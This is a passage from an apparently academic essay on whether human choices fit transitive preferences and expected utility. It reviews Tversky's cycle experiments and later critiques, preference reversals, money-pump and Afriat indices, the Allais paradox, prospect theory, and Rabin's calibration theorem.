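| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The students saw each prize as a figure but each chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so they could easily tell $5.00 from $4.75 but could hardly tell 8/24 of a disc from 7/24. Tversky expected some students to ignore the small difference in probability between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize. The difference between a and e is too large to ignore, so he expected the same students to choose e for its better chance. They would then prefer a to b, b to c, c to d, d to e, and e to a.

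Tversky wanted to know whether he could produce cycles reliably, not how common they are, so he ran a preliminary session with 18 students and kept the eight whose choices leaned towards the predicted pattern. Over five weekly sessions, these eight chose between each pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so that they wouldn't remember their earlier answers. At the end of each session, they played one of their chosen gambles for real money.

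Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if the student chose it more than half the time. The first student chose a over b in 75% of trials, b over c in 85%, c over d in 80% and d over e in 85%, but chose a over e in only 15%, so these preferences formed a cycle. Six of the eight students had at least one cycle, and every cycle ran in the predicted direction. One student said he took the higher payoff when the gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. Tversky asked him whether this could lead to intransitive choices, and he said he didn't think so but wasn't sure.

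Tversky called this rule a lexicographic semiorder. If two options differ by more than a threshold on the main attribute, that attribute decides. Otherwise, a second attribute does. He thought people use rules like this outside the laboratory. For example, a man sets out to buy the basic version of a car for $2,089. He adds power steering, then a radio, then power brakes, because each costs little compared with the car. He ends up with a car costing $2,593, and realises he would rather have the basic one than pay $504 for all the extras.

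Cycles can also arise when a person considers every attribute. Suppose someone scores three jobs from 1 to 3 on pay, hours and interest. Job A scores 1, 2 and 3, job B scores 2, 3 and 1, and job C scores 3, 1 and 2. She compares two jobs one attribute at a time, squares each difference to give large ones extra weight, and then adds up each job's advantages. Between A and B, B gets 1 for pay and 1 for hours, while A gets 4 for interest, so she prefers A. By the same arithmetic, she prefers B to C and C to A. Tversky proved that when options have three or more attributes, adding up differences in this way guarantees transitive preferences only if the person weights each difference in proportion to its size.

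Tversky doubted that people with intransitive preferences are irrational. Comparing options attribute by attribute is easier than giving each an overall score, and it usually leads to much the same choice. It fails when somebody has designed the options to exploit it, as Tversky had in his experiments.

### Noise around a ranking

Tversky's students didn't always give the same answer to the same question, which makes their cycles hard to interpret. His criterion, weak stochastic transitivity, requires that if someone chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, then she also chooses x over z at least half the time. But a person whose ranking changes from one choice to the next can violate it even if her ranking is transitive every time she chooses.

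In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) illustrate how transitive preferences can look cyclic. In their example, a student offers his supervisor a choice of two meeting places three times a week, and she always picks the one nearer to where she is teaching. On Mondays she ranks the alumni centre first, the library second and the coffee shop third. On Wednesdays the order is library, coffee shop, alumni centre, and on Fridays it is coffee shop, alumni centre, library. She therefore chooses the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. The student concludes that her preferences are cyclic, but her ranking is transitive on each day and changes only with where she is teaching.

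Regenwetter and colleagues therefore propose a different test, based on what they call a mixture model. In this model a person always has some transitive ranking, but the ranking can change from one choice to the next. The model still limits what she can do. Suppose she chooses x over y 90% of the time and y over z 90% of the time. She ranks y above x at most 10% of the time and z above y at most 10% of the time, so for at least 80% of the time she must rank x above y and y above z, and therefore x above z. If she chooses x over z only 70% of the time, no mixture of rankings can explain her choices. In general, writing P(x,y) for how often she chooses x over y, the model requires

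P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1.

This condition is called the triangle inequality. When there are at most five options and she must choose one option from each pair, some mixture of rankings fits her choice probabilities if and only if every triangle inequality holds.

Tversky's first student violated six of these inequalities. For example, he chose a over d 45% of the time and d over e 85% of the time, so he should have chosen a over e in at least 6 of 20 trials (30%), but he did so in only 3 (15%). Regenwetter and colleagues calculated that violations as large as his would arise by chance about a third of the time even if the mixture model were true of him. Six of Tversky's eight students violated the inequalities, but the violation was statistically significant for only one. One false positive among the original 18 volunteers would not be surprising.

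Regenwetter and colleagues also point out that Tversky's significance tests were wrong. Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne had shown in 1985 that, with the correct distribution, only one of the eight students significantly violated even weak stochastic transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues found more than 600 citations of Tversky's paper over 20 years, but fewer than 25 of Iverson and Falmagne's correction.

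Tversky's students also had to choose one gamble from each pair, and couldn't answer that they had no preference. If a student is indifferent between all five gambles, or can't compare them, and picks at random, her answers to the ten pairs can form 1,024 equally likely patterns. Only 120 of these contain no cycle, so she will appear to have cyclic preferences 88% of the time.

Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 students they had not screened. They used Tversky's gambles with prizes adjusted for inflation, a second set of cash gambles with equal average payouts, and a third set with prizes such as coffees and film rentals. Each student chose between each pair 20 times. Of the 54 sets of choices, two significantly violated the mixture model, both from the same student. At a 5% significance level, we would expect two or three by chance. The test was reasonably sensitive,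 since it rejected the mixture model about 77% of the time when they simulated choices from probabilities that violated it.

This result supports transitivity, but not quite the claim that a person has a single utility function. If her ranking changes from one minute to the next, a different utility function fits her at each moment. In the supervisor's case, we can recover a single function by adding her location to the description of the outcomes. We can't do the same for a student whose ranking of the same gambles changes for no reason that she or anyone else can identify.

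### Can transitive-looking data hide cycles?

Birnbaum's (2011) reply, *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that the evidence for cycles is weak but objects to the test. Suppose a woman answers the same three questions in 100 separate rounds. In 66 rounds she prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and in the other 34 she prefers B to A, C to B and A to C. Her preferences are cyclic in every round. But overall she chooses A over B 66% of the time, B over C 66% of the time and A over C 34% of the time. Since 0.66 + 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.98, these frequencies satisfy the triangle inequality. To detect her cycles, we need to know which answers she gave in the same round, and Tversky's surviving data don't include this.

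Birnbaum also disputes the significance tests' assumption that each answer is independent of the others. If it were, a student's answers in two neighbouring rounds would be no more alike than her answers in two distant ones. But Birnbaum found in the new data that, for 15 of the 18 students, answers tended to agree less the further apart the rounds were. A plausible explanation is that the students' preferences drifted as they became familiar with the gambles.

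He prefers a model in which a person has fixed preferences within each round but makes occasional mistakes in reading, comparing or pressing the button. If we ask each question twice in a round, we can estimate how often she makes a mistake without assuming anything about transitivity. Her two answers differ when she makes exactly one mistake, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e), where e is her error rate for that question. If her answers differ 18% of the time, her error rate is 10%. We can then ask how many of her cycles remain after allowing for mistakes at that rate.

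In *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order*, Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) applied this approach to 327 people choosing between gambles like Tversky's, but with prizes 100 times larger. They estimated that about 1% had truly intransitive preferences among the three gambles they analysed. Of the 183 people who answered most consistently, 77% had the same transitive ranking and another 9% had the reverse ranking.

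Their data also count against Tversky's rule. Suppose one gamble pays $4.25 with a 5% chance and $3.25 otherwise, and another pays $7.25 with a 5% chance and $1.25 otherwise. The probabilities are the same in both, so someone following a lexicographic semiorder should ignore them and choose by the prizes, and should make the same choice if we change 5% to 95% in both gambles. But 95% of people preferred the first gamble when the chance of the larger prize was 5%, and only 7% did when it was 95%. In later tests, Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose choices fitted any rule of this family.

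Birnbaum doesn't rule out that a few of Tversky's students really had cycles. One of the 18 students in the new experiment had the same cycle among four of the gambles in 12 of 20 rounds, which would be very unlikely by chance if the experiment had used only those four gambles. He suspects that the cause is perceptual. Someone who can't tell two discs apart will treat the chances as equal, even if she would otherwise weigh chances and prizes transitively.

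### Using response times

We can't infer a person's preferences from the frequencies of her choices alone, because she may make more mistakes in one direction than the other. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) also uses how long each choice took as evidence. People generally choose faster, and more consistently, when they clearly prefer one option than when they are close to indifferent.

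Their method assumes that a person's strength of preference at the moment of choosing is her true strength of preference plus an error that averages zero, and that she chooses faster when her momentary preference is stronger. Suppose she chose x within one second at least as often as she chose y within one second, and the same holds for every other time limit. Then, for any given strength, she preferred x at least that strongly no less often than she preferred y at least that strongly. Her average momentary preference therefore can't favour y. Since the errors average zero, her true preference can't favour y either, however the errors are distributed.

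Averaging also accounts for the supervisor's changing rankings. If a person's utilities for x and y change from moment to moment, her average preference between them is the difference between their average utilities. Each option has one average utility, so these average preferences can't form a cycle.

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two existing experiments, in which 60 and 30 people made repeated choices between gambles. One participant was offered three gambles in pairs: a 41% chance of $400, a 38% chance of $425 and a 35% chance of $450. She chose the $400 gamble over the $425 gamble in 65% of trials, the $425 gamble over the $450 gamble in 90%, and the $450 gamble over the $400 gamble in 60%. Her response times confirmed all three preferences, so her cycle counts as genuine under this method. Another participant had a cycle of similar frequencies, but her response times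 left one of the three preferences undetermined, so the method is inconclusive in her case.

The method could determine every preference in only about 21% of the possible cycles in the first experiment and 54% in the second. Among those, the median participant's preferences were intransitive in 19.7% and 9.1% of cases, respectively. These figures don't directly contradict Birnbaum's 1%, which is a share of people rather than of possible cycles. In the most common cycles, which resembled the first participant's, people accepted a series of slightly smaller prizes for slightly better chances, then reversed all of those trades in a single choice. This is the opposite of what Tversky's students did, although it could come from a similar habit of ignoring small differences, but in the prize rather than the probability.

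Alós-Ferrer and colleagues consider this conclusive evidence that intransitive preferences exist. It is the best evidence so far, but it depends heavily on the assumption that people choose faster when their preference is stronger. If a person's response times had nothing to do with how strongly she preferred an option, she would choose x as quickly as y, and the method would treat whichever she chose more often as her true preference. It would then find a cycle in the supervisor's choices. The method could also err in less extreme cases. People tend to speed up with practice, and if their preferences also drift, as Birnbaum's analysis suggests, a fast choice may reflect a later ranking instead of a stronger preference. Both experiments were also designed to study violations of transitivity, so we can't infer that a tenth of ordinary preferences are cyclic.

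### Choosing and pricing

A much more robust kind of inconsistency appears when experimenters ask about the same gambles in two different ways. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets like these:

- The safer bet: a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1.
- The riskier bet: a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

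The two bets have almost the same average payout. Many people chose the safer bet when they had to pick one, but put a higher price on the riskier bet when they had to value each separately. Of the 173 subjects in the first experiment, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1973) found the same pattern among gamblers playing with their own money at a Las Vegas casino.

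The economists David Grether and Charles Plott were sceptical. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they listed possible explanations that would have made the result irrelevant to economics, such as weak incentives, and designed experiments to rule them out. Subjects who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one 56% of the time without real payoffs and 70% of the time with them. The opposite reversal, choosing the riskier bet but pricing the safer one higher, occurred only 11% and 13% of the time, respectively, so careless mistakes are an unlikely explanation.

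Suppose a woman prices the riskier bet at $6 and the safer bet at $4, but chooses the safer one. If her prices are right, she is indifferent between the riskier bet and $6, prefers $6 to $4, and is indifferent between $4 and the safer bet. If her preferences were transitive, she would prefer the riskier bet, so her choice, taken at face value, makes them cyclic.

But her prices may be wrong. When she has to name a sum of money, she is likely to focus on the $16 prize, because it is also a sum of money. She may start from $16 and subtract too little for the 67% chance of losing. When she chooses between the bets, the chance of winning may matter more to her. In that case she has no cyclic preferences among the bets and the cash, but her answers depend on whether she is asked to price the bets or choose between them.

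In *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990), Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated the two explanations by also offering people a choice between each bet and a fixed sum between the two prices, $5 in our example. If the woman's preferences form a cycle, she will take the riskier bet over $5, and $5 over the safer bet. If she has merely priced the riskier bet too high, she will take $5 over that bet. Only about a tenth of the reversals were true cycles, and about two-thirds came from overpricing the riskier bet alone.

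The usual method of eliciting prices causes a further problem. Experimenters ask for the lowest price at which a person would sell a bet, draw an offer at random, and buy the bet if the offer is at least as high as her price. Someone who maximises expected utility does best by naming her true price. In the 1980s the economists Charles Holt, Edi Karni and Zvi Safra showed that naming the true price may not be best for someone who violates the independence axiom. Some preference reversals may therefore come from people who violate independence but have transitive preferences.

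These explanations preserve transitivity but somewhat weaken the claim that human values can be modelled as a utility function. To recover a person's utility function, we have to ask her something, and if choosing and pricing give different rankings of the same two bets, we need a reason to trust one of them. Tversky's experiment suggests that choices are distorted too, even though they look more natural than prices.

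Someone who acts on both her prices and her choices is open to a money pump. A trader sells her the riskier bet for $6, exchanges it for the safer bet, which she prefers, and buys that back for $4. She has lost $2 and has neither bet. *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* (Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu, 1990) reports trades of this kind with people who had shown reversals. The reversals largely disappeared after a few rounds of losses.

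This helps to explain why traders don't get rich from such people. The subjects may have learned that they had misjudged the riskier bet, or only that they shouldn't name high prices to this particular trader. We also can't infer that people who haven't had this experience have consistent valuations, since few of us ever trade the same item back and forth with someone trying to exploit us.

### How large are the inconsistencies?

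All of these experiments used options chosen to provoke inconsistency, but economists can also look for cycles in ordinary spending. If a woman buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, we infer that she likes the first at least as well. If the other was cheaper, we infer that she prefers the first, assuming she would always rather have more. We can then check whether these inferences form a cycle that includes at least one such preference. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat proved that a utility function can explain a finite list of purchases if and only if there is no such cycle.

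Suppose basket A contains 4 apples and 2 pears, and basket B contains 2 apples and 4 pears. In the first week apples cost $2 and pears $1, and a shopper buys A for $10 when B would have cost $8. In the second week apples cost $3 and pears $4, and she buys B for $22 when A would have cost $20. She seems to prefer A to B in the first week and B to A in the second.

Almost everyone fails such a strict test if we observe enough purchases, so economists also measure how badly they fail. Afriat's efficiency index measures this by how much we must shrink a person's budgets before the cycles disappear. In our example, the contradiction disappears if we assume that she considered only baskets costing less than 20/22 of what she spent, because this excludes A in the second week. Her score is therefore 20/22, or about 0.91, where 1 means perfect consistency. This means that some utility function explains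 her purchases if we allow her to waste up to about 9% of each budget.

The money-pump index instead measures how much money the cycle costs her. She spent $32 in total, but would have paid $28 for the same two baskets if she had bought B in the first week and A in the second. A trader could have bought each basket in the week it was cheaper, sold it to her in the other week, and kept the $4 difference, so her index is 4/32, or 12.5%.

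In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Syngjoo Choi, Shachar Kariv, Wieland Müller and Dan Silverman used the first index to score 1,182 Dutch adults on 25 decisions each. In each decision, participants divided a budget between two accounts, whose prices could differ, knowing that only one would pay out and that each was equally likely to. The average score was 0.881, which means that removing a participant's cycles required shrinking their budgets by about 12% on average. Simulated participants who chose at random scored considerably lower. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth. This suggests that the index measures something that matters outside the laboratory, though it doesn't show that consistency made people richer.

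Federico Echenique, Sangmok Lee and Matthew Shum applied the second index to the grocery purchases of 494 American households in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations* (2011). About four in five households had at least one cycle, but a typical cycle would have cost the household only about 6% of what it spent on the purchases involved.

These results support the claim that people approximately maximise a utility function. Most people violate the exact model, but for many purposes we could treat them as following it and be wrong by a small share of their budget. This may be accurate enough for an economist predicting how much bread people will buy after a price rise.

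But a high score on Afriat's index can also mean that a person had few chances to be inconsistent. If her income doubles and prices stay the same, she can't afford this year's basket on last year's budget, so no choice she makes can produce a cycle. The money-pump index has a similar weakness. The money a trader could extract from two purchases is the change in each good's price times the change in the quantity bought, summed over all goods. In our example, apples rose by $1 and pears by $3, and she bought two fewer apples and two more pears in the second week, so the trader gains $3 × 2 − $1 × 2 = $4. If grocery prices change by only a few per cent, the index will be small however erratically she shops.

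Many of these tests also provide little evidence about transitivity. In our example, she contradicts herself directly by choosing each of two baskets over the other, so no third basket is needed. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock, in *Transitivity of preferences*, work out the conditions on prices and incomes under which someone's purchases can form a longer cycle without any direct contradiction. Unless prices and incomes meet those conditions, assuming transitivity adds nothing to the test. Hugh Rose proved in 1958 that a longer cycle without a direct contradiction is impossible when there are only two goods. The Dutch participants chose between only two accounts, so their high scores are evidence that they rarely contradicted themselves directly, not that they avoided the longer cycles Tversky was looking for.

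A high score doesn't guarantee sensible choices either. A participant who put her whole budget into the first account every time would score a perfect 1, because her choices would be consistent with caring only about that account. But the two accounts were equally likely to pay out, so whenever the second was cheaper, putting her budget there would have given her the same chance of a larger prize.

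## Do people's choices under risk fit expected utility?

A person whose preferences are perfectly transitive can still violate the VNM axioms, because they also require independence. The French economist Maurice Allais challenged independence in 1953 with two imaginary choices. We can set them out as a draw of one ticket from 100, with prizes in millions of francs:

| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
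|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people choose A over B because they would rather be rich for certain than take even a small risk of getting nothing. The same people choose D over C because they will probably get nothing either way, and D has the larger prize.

No utility function fits this pair of choices. If a woman prefers A to B, then

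u(100) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(500) + 0.89u(100),

and subtracting 0.89u(100) from both sides leaves 0.11u(100) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(500). If she also prefers D to C, then

0.90u(0) + 0.10u(500) > 0.11u(100) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) leaves 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(500) > 0.11u(100). The two results contradict each other whatever numbers we put in.

The table shows why this violates independence. Tickets 12–100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they shouldn't affect either choice. On the other eleven tickets, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D.

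Allais's second example produces the common-ratio effect. In a version by Kahneman and Tversky, 80% of people preferred 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second choice offers the same prizes as the first, with each chance of winning divided by four. If we set u(0) = 0, the first preference implies u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000). Dividing by four gives 0.25u(3,000) > 0.2u(4,000), which contradicts the second preference. The woman who lost $100 in the money pump for independence had preferences of this kind, though the draw gave her a two-in-three chance rather than one in four.

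### Gains, losses and prospect theory

Kahneman and Tversky published their version in *Prospect Theory* (1979), together with a different kind of problem for expected utility. They asked one group to imagine receiving 1,000 pounds and then choosing between another 500 for certain and a 50% chance of another 1,000; 84% took the certain 500. They asked a second group to imagine receiving 2,000 pounds and then choosing between losing 500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing 1,000; 69% took the gamble.

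In both cases the certain option leaves a person 1,500 richer, and the gamble leaves her 1,000 or 2,000 richer with equal probability. If her utility depends only on how much money she ends up with, she should choose the same way in both. We could still fit a utility function to different choices by counting "1,500 after a loss" and "1,500 after a gain" as different outcomes. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* considers this approach for a similar case, in which people look more favourably on a rescue when told that 600 of 1,000 people will survive than when told that 400 will die. It points out that most people, on reflection, would deny that the wording matters much to them.

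In prospect theory, a person evaluates each outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, usually what she has now, rather than as a final outcome. Each extra pound matters less the further she is from the reference point, in either direction. Losses weigh more heavily than equal gains, which Kahneman and Tversky call loss aversion. She also replaces each probability p with a decision weight w(p), which is higher than p for small probabilities and lower than p for large ones. For simple gambles, she chooses the option with the highest total of w(p)v(x) across its outcomes, where v(x) is the value of a gain or loss of x.

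We can check that this accounts for the common-ratio effect by using formulas from Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*. For gains they take v(x) = x^0.8 and

w(p) = p^0.7 / (p^0.7 + (1 − p)^0.7)^(1/0.7).

Then v(3,000) is about 605 and v(4,000) about 761. An 80% chance gets a weight of only 0.676, while chances of 25% and 20% get weights of 0.293 and 0.256.

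- In the first choice, the certain 3,000 is worth 605 and the gamble 0.676 × 761 ≈ 514, so she takes the certain sum.
- In the second, the chance of 3,000 is worth 0.293 × 605 ≈ 177 and the chance of 4,000 is worth 0.256 × 761 ≈ 195, so she takes the chance of 4,000.

If she used the true probabilities with the same v, she would narrowly prefer the chance of 4,000 both times. Her preference reverses because the weight falls by about a third when the probability drops from 100% to 80%, but by only an eighth when it drops from 25% to 20%, which is the same proportional drop.

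The same formulas explain the choices about gains and losses. They give an even chance a weight of 0.457, so a 50% chance of gaining 1,000 is worth about 80% as much as a certain gain of 500, and she takes the certain gain. If losses follow the same curve, a 50% chance of losing 1,000 is only about 80% as bad as a certain loss of 500, so she gambles.

It is less clear how far prospect theory departs from a utility function. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* notes that a utility function can easily include loss aversion if people care about gains and losses as such. Decision weights are harder to include. We could treat them as the person's degrees of belief, but then she believes that an event with a known probability of 1% is considerably more likely than that. The textbook adds that people's weights tend to be closer to the true probabilities when they have seen how often an event happens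 than when they have read its probability as a percentage. This suggests that some of the distortion comes from how people understand the question.

### How robust are these effects?

Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 samples were small, with at most 141 people answering any question. *Replicating Patterns of Prospect Theory for Decision under Risk* (Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues, 2020) put 17 of the original questions to 4,098 people in 19 countries, with the sums converted to present-day local currency. The original result held for 94% of the questions, and 12 of the 13 comparisons between questions matched prospect theory's predictions. The effects were usually smaller than in 1979.

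About 44% of people's pairs of answers fitted expected utility, and another 47% fitted only prospect theory. This is somewhat weaker evidence for prospect theory than it seems, because any pair that fits expected utility also fits some version of prospect theory. Only one of the four possible pairs counts against prospect theory, so a person answering at random would fit it about three-quarters of the time. The questions were also hypothetical, and Kahneman and Tversky had picked them to make expected utility fail.

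Experimenters have tried many other versions of Allais's first example, with widely varying results. *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox* (Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko, 2022) reanalysed 81 of them and concluded that the paradox is fragile. The usual pattern, A and D, was significantly more common than its opposite, B and C, in 38 versions. Neither was significantly more common in 27, and the opposite pattern was more common in the remaining 16.

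People's choices depend on the size of the prizes and on how experimenters describe the gambles. In a 1989 study by the economist John Conlisk, 44% of people chose A and D when the prizes were imaginary millions of dollars. When he presented the same gambles as a series of steps, only 11% did. In his pilot experiment with small real prizes, 90% of people made choices consistent with expected utility. Blavatskyy and colleagues also point to two student groups in a study by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller, where the top prize was about $28 and only 5% and 8% of students violated expected utility. Blavatskyy and colleagues consider a theory remarkably successful if it explains the choices of nine people out of ten.

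But these students' choices were easy. If we scale Allais's prizes down so that the largest is $28, A pays $5.60 for certain and B pays $7.78 on average. Few people are cautious enough about such small sums to take A, and almost anyone who takes B will also take D. The students chose consistently, but they had little reason to do otherwise, like the shopper whose income doubles while prices stay the same.

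The versions that produce the opposite pattern don't support expected utility either, because choosing B and C violates independence as much as choosing A and D. Allais's option B shifts 11% of the probability away from the middle prize, almost all of it to the top prize. The opposite pattern tends to appear when experimenters split the shifted probability more evenly between the top prize and nothing. In one such experiment, 56% of people chose B and C and 3% chose A and D. The fragility of the Allais paradox is therefore at least as much a problem for theories designed to explain it.

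The common-ratio effect is somewhat more reliable. *How common is the common-ratio effect?* (Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann, 2022) found it in 59% of 143 designs, no significant effect in 30%, and the reverse in 11%. The ratio had the strongest influence, with the effect appearing more often the more the experimenter scaled down the chances.

### Preferences or noise?

People sometimes answer the same question differently, as they did in the experiments on transitivity, and these random errors could produce a common-ratio effect by themselves. Suppose a woman satisfies expected utility, slightly prefers the certain 3,000, and chooses it 80% of the time. Dividing all the chances by four makes the difference in expected utility between her options a quarter as large, but her errors may stay the same size. If they do, and they follow a normal distribution, she will choose the chance of 3,000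 only about 58% of the time. If her errors in the two choices are also independent, she will show the common-ratio effect in about 33% of pairs and its reverse in about 12%, even though her underlying preferences satisfy independence.

*Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2024) therefore asked people to name sums of money instead of choosing between gambles. In our example, one question would be what certain sum is as good as an 80% chance of 4,000. The other would be what sum, received with a 25% chance, is as good as a 20% chance of 4,000. Someone who satisfies expected utility should name the same sum both times, while someone with a genuine common-ratio preference should name a larger sum the second time. The experiment, run online with 900 participants, found no systematic common-ratio preference.

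Echenique and Tserenjigmid dispute this conclusion. They argue that average valuations are unreliable when utility is curved, because overestimating a gamble's utility raises the sum a person names by more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. Her average answer is therefore too high, and the bias is greater in questions where she makes larger errors.

They prefer a stricter test, which counts a common-ratio effect only when most choices favour the certain prize in the first pair and most favour the larger prize in the second. The woman in our example would not pass this test, because her errors move her choices closer to an even split but never past it. Kahneman and Tversky's result passes easily. Echenique and Tserenjigmid find that 41% of the 143 designs show the effect by this test and 7% show the reverse.

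This test can still go wrong for a group. Suppose two-thirds of its members prefer the safer option in both pairs, but choose at random in the second because the options are so similar. The other third prefer the riskier option in both and always choose it. Two-thirds of the group will then choose the certain prize in the first pair, but only one-third will choose the safer option in the second, even though everyone's preferences fit expected utility. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that if we allow for such errors, hardly any result could count against expected utility. In 10,000 simulated experiments on people who followed prospect theory, the standard that allows for these errors detected violations in only 3 experiments, and theirs in 9,727.

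Lopsided errors of this sort seem unlikely to explain all the experiments in which the majority choice reverses. But the percentages in the older literature probably overstate how many people have such preferences, and the effect depends heavily on which gambles people are offered. When Echenique and Tserenjigmid applied their own test to choices collected by McGranaghan and colleagues, they found the effect in 10% of cases and the opposite effect in another 10%.

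### Small stakes and large ones

Expected utility has a separate problem even if people never violate independence. Like Bernoulli, economists usually explain caution about gambles by the curvature of utility, meaning that an extra dollar adds less utility the richer a person is. In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory: A Calibration Theorem* (2000), the economist Matthew Rabin proved that this curvature can't plausibly explain caution about modest sums.

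Suppose a woman would turn down an even chance of winning $110 or losing $100, however rich she was. This seems reasonable. It means winning $110 would add less utility than losing $100 would remove. If each extra dollar is worth less than the one before, the last dollar she could win is worth less than 100/110, or 10/11, of the last dollar she could lose. Those two dollars are about $210 apart, so the value of a dollar to her falls by at least an eleventh every time she becomes $210 richer.

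This decline compounds, so an extra dollar is worth at most 39% as much to her once she is $2,100 richer, and at most 0.007% once she is $21,000 richer. If one dollar at her present wealth is worth one unit of utility, the first $210 she wins is worth at most 210 units, the next $210 at most 10/11 of that, and so on, so no prize can be worth more than 210 × 11 = 2,310 units. Each dollar also becomes at least a tenth more valuable with every $210 she loses, so losing $1,680 lowers her utility by at least 2,401 units. She must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $1,680 or winning a billion dollars. Rabin's more exact calculation shows that she would refuse such a bet even if she stood to lose only $1,000, however large the prize.

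Almost nobody would refuse that bet, though many people refuse the small one. *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory: A Calibration Exercise* (Schechter, 2006) describes a reply by James Cox and Vjollca Sadiraj, who argue that the problem affects only utility functions defined over total wealth, not those defined over income. They are right, but if the woman's utility depends on what each gamble adds to her present wealth, two routes to the same final wealth can have different utilities, as they did for the people who imagined receiving 1,000 or 2,000 pounds.

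Giving up independence isn't enough to solve the problem, since *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) showed that similar arguments apply to many of the alternatives. Rabin suspected that loss aversion was the main cause. Suppose losses count twice as much as gains and v(x) = x^0.8, as before. The small bet is unattractive because $110 is worth only 1.08 times as much as $100, less than the 2 needed. But $3,000 is worth 2.4 times as much as $1,000, so she would accept an even chance of winning $3,000 or losing $1,000. Her caution comes from counting losses more than gains, and it doesn't accumulate as the sums get larger.

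### How good is the approximation?

A model can be wrong and still predict well. *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg, Liang and Mullainathan, 2022) proposes an index that compares a model's predictions with a crude baseline and with the best possible prediction from the same information. Even the best possible prediction has some error, because different people value the same gamble differently. If the baseline's error is 100, the best possible error is 60 and the model's error is 70, the model captures 30 of the 40 points of possible improvement, or 75%. For the sums of money people considered as good as simple two-prize gambles, prospect theory captured about 95% of the predictable variation.

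Expected utility can't fit people's choices if they overvalue small chances of a prize and undervalue large ones. A utility function curved enough to explain their caution about a 90% chance would predict more caution about a 5% chance than they show.

Prospect theory does less well on a wider range of problems. Joshua Peterson and colleagues collected choices on almost 10,000 pairs of gambles for *Using Large-Scale Experiments and Machine Learning to Discover Theories of Human Decision-Making* (2021). They had a computer search for the best utility function, then for the best combination of value and probability weighting functions. The combination predicted choices better than the utility function alone, but a model that let a gamble's value depend on the alternative did better still. This is a more basic departure from expected utility than distorted probabilities are, because it means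 a gamble has no fixed value for a person to maximise.

More recent studies reach similar conclusions. *Predicting Human Decisions with Behavioural Theories and Machine Learning* (Plonsky et al., 2025) describes a model that predicts choices between gambles better than dozens of earlier ones. It builds on a theory that people are drawn to the higher average payout but are also swayed by simple considerations such as avoiding the worst outcome. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (2026), McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues tested both of Allais's effects across a wide range of prizes and probabilities, and found regularities that no leading alternative to expected utility explains.

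Expected utility is still useful, because its errors are concentrated in certain kinds of choice. Echenique and Tserenjigmid took an imaginary person who follows prospect theory and worked out her choices for 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. She showed the common-ratio effect in only 383 of them, or 10.5%, and in all of those the certain prize was within 20% of the gamble's average payout. In the others, one option was usually so much better that distorting the probabilities didn't change her choice. So for an arbitrary pair of gambles, the two theories will often give the same prediction.

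The approximation is much worse when we need to know how much a person values something, especially when the probabilities are small. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* suggests that a 1% chance might get a weight of 5%. A woman who values money roughly in proportion to its amount would then pay about £50 for a 1% chance of £1,000. The average payout is £10, and an expected-utility model that makes her at all averse to risk implies she would pay less than £10.

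## Why is the discount schedule supposed to be exponential?

The utility function in the discounted utility model is supported by von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but the constant discount rate originally had no such axioms to support it. Samuelson adopted it in 1937 for simplicity, and Callender quotes him as finding it "extremely doubtful whether we can learn much" from a person who behaved that way. Yet by 2016 a behavioural economics textbook called the assumptions behind exponential discounting the "axioms of rationality for time discounting".

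Earlier economists had objected to discounting itself, whatever its shape. William Stanley Jevons wrote in 1871 that a person of perfect good sense would give future pleasures the same weight as present ones, allowing only for uncertainty. The modern standard allows a person to discount by as much as 90% a day, but requires her to apply the same rate to every day of delay.

### Plans that later selves will keep

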